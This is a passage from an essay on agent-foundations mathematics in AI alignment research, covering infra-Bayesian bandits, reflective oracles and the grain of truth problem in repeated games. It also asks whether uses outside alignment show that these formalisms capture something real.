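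Much of the later work looks like ordinary learning theory. Kosoy motivated her thesis with traffic and medicine, and Appel and Kosoy motivated their paper with household robots, self-driving cars and an investment portfolio. But Kosoy and Pathak open with the danger of a misaligned superintelligence and call their result a small step toward alignment, so the examples seem to reflect the audience more than a change of purpose. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that the founding post now recommends instead of itself, also traces the framework to Kosoy's alignment agenda.

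The researchers and funding came mostly from the AI alignment community, where the theory began. Kosoy is an author of all three bandit papers. MIRI helped fund her thesis and her paper with Appel, while Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported her paper with Pathak. Aryal and colleagues come from many universities but worked together through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

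The bandit results need credal sets, most clearly in the proof that replaces a robust process with a simpler description, but not the additions made in 2020. All three papers define a hypothesis with the plain credal sets of Levi and Walley, without scales or offsets, and only Aryal and colleagues' agent relies on the new update rule. Someone starting from Walley's theory and Foster's coefficient could in principle have reached the same theorems, though Kosoy and Appel got there through their interest in unrealizable environments.

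Learning theorists have had a good opportunity to take up the work, since Appel and Kosoy published at COLT, the field's main conference. The closest outside research that Kosoy and Pathak describe is parallel to theirs. Pour, Mansouri and Shai Ben-David studied learners that predict labels, where each hypothesis permits a set of labels and any label in the set counts as correct. The theory had attracted some notice by 2023, when nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, had a short entry on infra-Bayesianism, but the entry only describes the framework. The clearest benefit to an outside problem is the improved bound for Tian and colleagues' robust decision processes. That result is recent, and in the one follow-up described here, Kosoy and Pathak return to linear bandits and leave those processes for later.

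## Reflective oracles and a problem from the theory of learning in games

Infra-Bayesian learners do not need a hypothesis that is exactly right. Economists who study learning in games had looked for ways to guarantee that players have such a hypothesis. This is difficult because each player's hypothesis has to correctly describe a rival who is also learning to predict that player.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer said that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually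 predict each other accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

### When the best response falls outside the class

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. If players gave every strategy in such a class some probability and then played best responses, each player would have given some probability to the strategies the others actually use.

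*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no set round, which defects only after the opponent does. A player who expects an opponent from this class gains nothing by cooperating after either player has defected, so the only decision is when to defect first. The player's best response is therefore always in the class.

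This no longer holds when tit for tat is added. The payoffs are the same as in the FairBot example. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player values each round at 90% of the one before. It assigns probability 0.3 to its opponent playing tit for tat and 0.7 to its opponent always defecting.

| Plan | Expected total |
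|---|---|
| Always defect | $0.3\times 3 = 0.90$ |
| Play tit for tat | $0.3\times 20 - 0.7\times 1 = 5.30$ |
| Defect once, then cooperate for good if the opponent's first move was to cooperate | $0.3\times(3-0.9+16.2) = 5.49$ |

The last plan is best because the opponent's first move reveals its strategy whatever the player does, and the player loses little by defecting in that round. But the plan isn't in the class, because tit for tat never defects first and the other strategies never return to cooperation. An opponent who assigns probability only to strategies in the class gives this plan probability zero, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply.

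Adding the new plan would create new best responses. The class of all strategies is too large, because no prior can give positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies. A prior can cover all the computable strategies, but the best response to it is generally not computable, as with AIXI. Economists also proved several impossibility results. For instance, Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) found very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

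### An oracle for programs that consult it

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with a single round of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because whatever they show, the loser would want to switch. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts wouldn't help, because the players would then be programs that use the device, and it can't predict those.

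Their solution is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may toss coins and may consult the same device. A question consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Write $M^O$ for $M$ running with access to the oracle $O$, and let 1 mean yes and 0 mean no. For programs that are certain to finish with output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if

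$$P(M^O=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M^O=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. If the oracle says yes with probability $a$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

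- If $a$ is above 0.5, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, so $a$ would be 0.
- If $a$ is below 0.5, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, so $a$ would be 1.
- If $a$ is 0.5, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Only a fair coin toss is consistent. If the program's query used 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to return yes 30% of the time.

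### Why a reflective oracle exists

It is less obvious that one oracle can answer every question consistently. An oracle can be described by a table that lists the probability of a yes for each question. Any such table determines how the programs would behave, and therefore which answers the definition allows. The table is a reflective oracle if every entry is one of the answers allowed for that question.

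Brouwer's theorem, which logical induction uses to set prices, doesn't apply directly here because the allowed answer jumps. For the contrary program, it is 1 when $a$ is just below 0.5 and 0 when $a$ is just above. At exactly 0.5, every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed, which fills the gap. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem handles rules like this, which assign a set of results to each input, as long as the sets are convex and fit together without breaks. Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version because the table has infinitely many entries.

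John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria, and the connection is close. Suppose an agent has two actions, 1 and 0, with expected payoffs $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability above one half, where that program's actual probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(u(1)-u(0)+1\bigr).$$

The oracle answers yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better, so the agent takes the action that the answer indicates.

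In matching pennies, let $s$ be the probability that the player who wants a match shows heads, and let $t$ be the other player's probability of heads. The formula gives $t$ for the first player and $1-s$ for the second. If $s$ were above one half, the second player would always show tails. The first would then always show tails too, making $s$ zero. A similar contradiction rules out every case except $s=t=\tfrac12$, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

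Fallenstein and colleagues proved this for every finite game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, and sketched the extension to more actions. They also proved that each equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers must each choose a side of the road, both choose the left under some oracles and both choose the right under others.

### A class that contains its own best responses

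Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large class with a grain of truth. They fixed one oracle and included everything that a randomized program with access to it can compute. They then proved in three steps that the class contains its own best responses.

1. List the programs. Some never finish, and no ordinary program can weed all of those out. The oracle gets around this by assigning the missing probability to one output or another, so every program on the list yields proper probabilities.
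2. Average their predictions, weighted by a prior. A program with the oracle can compute suitable probabilities for this mixture, so the mixture belongs to the class.
3. Choose the best action against the mixture. A program can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes but can never confirm an exact tie. The oracle can compare the two values directly, and in a tie any answer is acceptable.

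The class therefore contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class.

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that an ordinary program can approximate one. At stage $k$, the program tries answers to the first $k$ questions, using probabilities in steps of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any stage.

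Players who don't know what game they are in can keep playing badly even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose one player in repeated matching pennies is almost sure that departing from the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails will bring zero reward forever, and the other has the same fear about showing tails. Neither experiments, so the player who wants a mismatch loses two rounds in three forever, although showing tails more often would help. Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores at random. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use it, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

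Leike and colleagues had written that, for players who do know the game, convergence followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, acknowledges that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove this. It proves this for any computable repeated game and extends the oracles to more than two possible outputs. It also corrects the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

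### How the proof avoids the impossibility results

John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions together. One is that for every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves that the randomized one makes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this condition, using a variant of the contrary program. In round $t$, their strategy queries the oracle about program number $t$ on the list and makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so in some round it makes a move to which the contrary strategy gives zero probability.

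Foster and Young's argument relies on small random changes to the payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the random changes give an exact tie probability zero. The players therefore make definite moves, which a rival who had learned to predict them would exploit. Wyeth and colleagues answer that the payoffs in their setting can't be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected payoffs exactly equal. The answer is sound, but it relies on the oracle to create the ties that Foster and Young had ruled out.

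### Solved or open?

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak wrote that the grain of truth problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They cite the 2015, 2016 and 2025 papers, so they knew of the claimed solution.

Kosoy and Pathak's solution would be a "general and natural" class of strategies containing a learner that achieves low regret against the class. Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues instead ask for players who eventually do nearly as well as possible from whatever position they have reached. Suppose a player defects once, as an experiment, against an opponent who never forgives. Defecting is then its best option, so it meets the standard of Leike and colleagues if it keeps defecting. But it earns 0 per round when always cooperating would have earned it 2, so its regret against that benchmark grows by 2 every round.

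Kosoy and Pathak do not call the reflective-oracle class "natural", and their introduction does not explain why. The most likely objection is to the oracle itself, since programs can only approximate it and all the players must share the same one. If the two drivers consulted different oracles, one might drive on the left and the other on the right. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real people, though they speculate that it might suit people who share a culture.

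The theorem shows that a rich class with consistent beliefs can exist, which Kalai and Lehrer's result required. It is still unknown whether learners that a computer could run can achieve low regret against a similarly broad class. Kosoy and Pathak use robust bandits to avoid needing a grain of truth.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper uses reflective oracles, which it calls a "landmark mathematical construction", to show that these agents have a grain of truth about a world that includes themselves. Most of the researchers work on a Google team that studies learning among several agents, and Hutter is a coauthor.

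The agents in the 2015 paper reason causally, so they play Nash equilibria and defect against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' work treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so two copies can cooperate without reading each other's code. Their prior favours worlds with short descriptions. Two similar programs have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones, so the prior gives higher probability to worlds where the agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for these agents and prove that they converge to one of them.

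*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the oracles to prediction when a hypothesis describes only part of the data. Suppose each bit at an even position in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the bits at odd positions follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, although a normalized version succeeds. Kusum compares the oracle-based predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule at even positions and copies the predictor's own forecasts at odd ones. A program with access to the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so it is in the predictor's hypothesis class. The predictor's total loss in bits therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most the length of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. If this bound is 30 bits, the predictor can assign the correct bit a probability of one half or less at no more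 than 30 even positions, however long the sequence.

### A familiar field, a new problem

Game theory was an aim from the start. Fallenstein and colleagues subtitled their 2015 paper "A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" and announced the result about Nash equilibria in the abstract. But they didn't mention Kalai and Lehrer or learning in repeated games, so the grain of truth result counts as unplanned under the definition used here. It does so only narrowly, since two of the three authors helped to produce it a year later. Fallenstein and colleagues did foresee the later work on prediction in outline, since they proposed a version of Solomonoff's predictor that could model a world containing itself.

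The researchers came from more than one research community. MIRI supported the 2015 paper and employed Taylor and Fallenstein, but Leike was then at the Australian National University. In 2009, Hutter had listed the grain of truth problem among the open problems of his own field. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the 2025 proof, and Wyeth was one of Kusum's mentors. Meulemans and colleagues, the most independent users, present their work as a contribution to multi-agent learning.

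The grain of truth result clearly needed the formalism. The oracle is essential for listing the strategies, mixing them and breaking ties, although the last step for known games is Kalai and Lehrer's own theorem. Wyeth and colleagues say that only small classes were known before, and they leave open whether a quite different construction could also work. Economists had meanwhile pursued other approaches, such as Yuichi Noguchi's 2015 *Econometrica* paper on convergence to near-equilibrium among Bayesian players who optimize only approximately.

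Researchers who study idealized learning agents have built on reflective oracles for a decade. It is unclear whether economists who study learning in games have used or cited them.

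## What outside use can and cannot show

Reflective oracles helped with a problem from the economics of learning a year after they were introduced. Researchers have worked on Löbian cooperation for more than a decade, mostly on questions its developers had already raised. How much should either fact change anyone's opinion of the mathematics?

People who work on agent foundations choose their definitions largely by intuition, adjusting each one until it looks right on the examples they have in mind. If a definition merely fits their intuitions, there is no reason to expect it to work on problems they never considered. If a definition does work on one, it most likely captures some structure that the new problem shares with those examples.

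Turing's machine is a better example of this than Altair realized. Turing devised it to settle a question in pure logic that David Hilbert had posed, and other people later found it useful for their own purposes. Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but two commenters doubted this, and one cited Andrew Hodges's biography.

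An outside use can raise the chance that a formalism captures something real about reasoning much more than the lack of one lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 formalisms capture something real, that 30% of those are used outside the field within ten years, and that 5% of the other 80 are too, by luck. Ten formalisms would then have an outside use, and six of them would capture something real. A formalism with an outside use would therefore have a 60% chance of capturing something real, up from 20%. Without one, the chance would fall only to 16%.

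### Remembered successes

One of Altair's commenters, who does not work on AI safety, warned that people forget the mathematics nobody used. The commenter also suggested that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, in which case we can learn little about agency from Turing's success.

Another commenter responded by listing ideas that came more from thought than from experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. This commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a failure rate alone doesn't measure the value of the successes. The critic replied that the listed ideas survived because scientists tested them against observations, and that a researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong.

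The value of successes is a good reason to fund speculative mathematics, but it doesn't justify inferring insight from use, because that inference depends on the failure rate. Even if none of six formalisms captured anything real, the numbers above would give a 26% chance that at least one found an outside use. So a single success can't vindicate the field, and anyone judging it also has to count failures such as finite factored sets, which have no known outside application.

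The six formalisms discussed here are a selection. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, and only one of them, logical induction, is among the six. The reviewers thought most highly of a different result, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover that reasons about systems like itself. A fair count of outside use would include that paper and the other three results.

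### Makers who apply their own tools

The researchers who developed reflective oracles, infra-Bayesian theory and causal influence diagrams also did much of the later work with them. Researchers who know a tool well can search through many problems until they find one that suits it, and they rarely publish their failed attempts. Suppose this searching raises the chance of an outside use to 50% for real formalisms and to 20% for the rest. In the example above, an outside use would then raise the chance that a formalism is real from 20% to 38% instead of 60%.

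The best reply is that a proof is valid whoever writes it, so the question is who chose the problem. Other people had already posed the grain of truth problem and published the regret bound that Appel and Kosoy improved, so the makers of the formalism could not have shaped either problem to fit it. Ashurst and colleagues had more freedom because they defined their own measure of disparity, though Plecko and Bareinboim's parallel work suggests the question was natural.

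### Older mathematics

Löb's theorem, influence diagrams and credal sets are decades older than agent foundations. An application that needs only the older part of a formalism is evidence of the older authors' insight. The bandit theorems, for instance, need only plain credal sets.

A strict version of this objection would deny credit even to Turing, since his proof adapted an argument of Cantor's. A fairer test is whether the application still works without the new part. The grain of truth proof doesn't work without the oracle, so the oracle's inventors deserve credit for the proof. Soares made a similar judgement about AIXI in 2017. He said its influence had been limited partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, and the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts.

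Choosing the right old tool also takes some insight, and Kosoy and Appel's interest in unrealizable environments led them to credal sets. This is evidence that they chose a good problem, but only indirect evidence for the formalism they built.

### Too soon to tell

Kepler found a use for the ellipse well over a thousand years after the Greeks had studied it, while the founding texts of these six formalisms date only from 2014 to 2021. MIRI's concentrated effort was also short. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that agent foundations became its focus in 2013 and that by 2017 it was moving its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Altair told his critics in 2025 that he had been working on the problem for a little over three years, did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and might need a few more years to get one.

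Whether this mathematics is too new to be judged by its outside uses depends on how quickly useful mathematics is normally applied elsewhere. If a real insight has a 5% chance each year of being put to outside use, the chance of no such use is 77% after five years and 54% after twelve, so a lack of uses is almost uninformative. At 20% a year, the figures are 33% and 7%, and twelve years without a use would be a bad sign. Nobody knows the true rate, but the uses that did appear often came quickly, as with the grain of truth result, which suggests that the rate isn't tiny.

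Trying a formalism on a new problem used to take an expert months, but this excuse for the lack of outside uses will probably get weaker. An AI model has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's bounds, and another model wrote open problems for Levine. If AI models can test a formalism against hundreds of problems in other fields, another five years without a use would be much stronger evidence against its usefulness there than the last five.

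### Mathematics that only alignment needs

A formalism could also do everything its makers hoped for and have no other use. MIRI deliberately chose problems that mattered for alignment and that few others studied. A sound theory of when an AI should trust a smarter successor might be vital to the people building that AI even if economists and logicians had no use for it, and the lack of outside use would not count against the theory.

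Some safety researchers would prefer mathematics with few other uses. Defenders of mathematical safety research argue that it is among the work least likely to make AI more capable, so it does little harm if it fails. They also argue that theory identified problems that machine learning researchers now study, that nobody knows how much time is left, and that methods that align roughly human-level AI may not work on far more capable systems. None of these arguments depends on whether anyone outside alignment uses the theorems. If a theory of planning were adopted outside alignment because it helped companies build better planners, these researchers might well regret it.

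Outside use isn't sufficient either. Another of Altair's commenters compared agent foundations with string theory, since researchers in both fields study things they can't put in a laboratory. String theory has given geometers a lot of new mathematics, but that hasn't established that the theory describes the physical world. Likewise, the grain of truth result may show that reflective oracles are good mathematics without showing that they describe any agent somebody will build.

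Funders therefore asked whether the research would help with alignment. Open Philanthropy's advisers and outside reviewers mostly found the work they read in 2016 "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks like the more likely outcome.

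Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours studying the agenda for Open Philanthropy, published his estimates in 2017. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that its formalisms would apply to early advanced AI systems. He put the chance that a mature version would significantly help at about 20% if people did little other alignment research, taking into account how few AI researchers supported the work. His final estimate was about 10%, because he thought other approaches were more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, partly because few others would.

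Dewey interpreted a lack of outside interest differently in two fields. Professional philosophers had shown little interest in MIRI's decision theory, but he believed it was a significant step forward, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. He attributed the others' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He took AI researchers' lack of interest as evidence against the agenda, because some of them had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction. His approach seems right, because a lack of interest is stronger evidence against the work when specialists have looked at it and when they have accepted other ideas from the same people.

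MIRI's change of strategy is mostly evidence that it thought time was short. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. When the agent foundations team left that summer, *MIRI updates* (2024) praised its "stellar work" but said that its sponsors, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought time was too short. Time may not have been the only reason. Someone writing for MIRI said in the comments that it would go on sponsoring some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations in particular. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

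Others took over part of the work. *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) reports that a sister project supporting learning-theoretic research on AI safety had hired Appel.

### Recruiting mathematicians

Levine's invitation of September 2026 is the clearest recent sign of interest from a university mathematician. He asks colleagues to choose theorems for the good they could do outside mathematics, which he calls a civic stance. He presents Löbian cooperation, logical induction and causal influence diagrams as mathematics for AI safety, and calls the theorem that two FairBots cooperate "deeply surprising". He does not discuss finite factored sets, infra-Bayesian theory or reflective oracles.

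This is outside uptake in one sense, because Levine had no part in making these formalisms and thinks they deserve other mathematicians' time. But he recommends them for their intended purpose, so his invitation doesn't show that they have a second, unplanned use. He also seems to have come to the mathematics through concern about AI. When he spoke on the same theme at the Newton Institute in Cambridge in October 2024, his abstract discussed language models and a topic from probability theory, and mentioned none of the six formalisms.

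Levine's open problems suggest how much of the new effort these formalisms might attract. Only two of the eight come from the formalisms, and the rest are about neural networks. One is his question about proof lengths in Löb's theorem. The other concerns Richens and Everitt's theorem that an observer can recover an agent's causal knowledge from its choices. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each choice, and Levine asks how many experiments the observer would need after seeing only individual choices. He also spends a paragraph on logical induction, suggesting its use to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate before anyone finds a proof, but he poses no open problem about it.

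Earlier attempts to recruit mathematicians had little lasting effect. A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* recalls that between about 2012 and 2014 MIRI described alignment as more a mathematics problem than a programming problem and tried to divide it into pieces mathematicians would enjoy, but later mostly gave up. Conditions may be better now. Yevgeny Liokumovich's *Lecture 05* (2026), for example, was part of a series on mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute in Toronto.

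If the new effort succeeds, many more papers will use these formalisms, and most of their authors will have come to work on AI safety. Those papers could correct mistakes, as the discovery of the gap in Critch's proof did, and their authors would be more independent of MIRI than most earlier authors. But a rising number of citations would not by itself show that the mathematics is useful outside AI safety. Stronger evidence would be a logician answering Levine's question about the length of proofs and other logicians then using the answer in work unrelated to AI.
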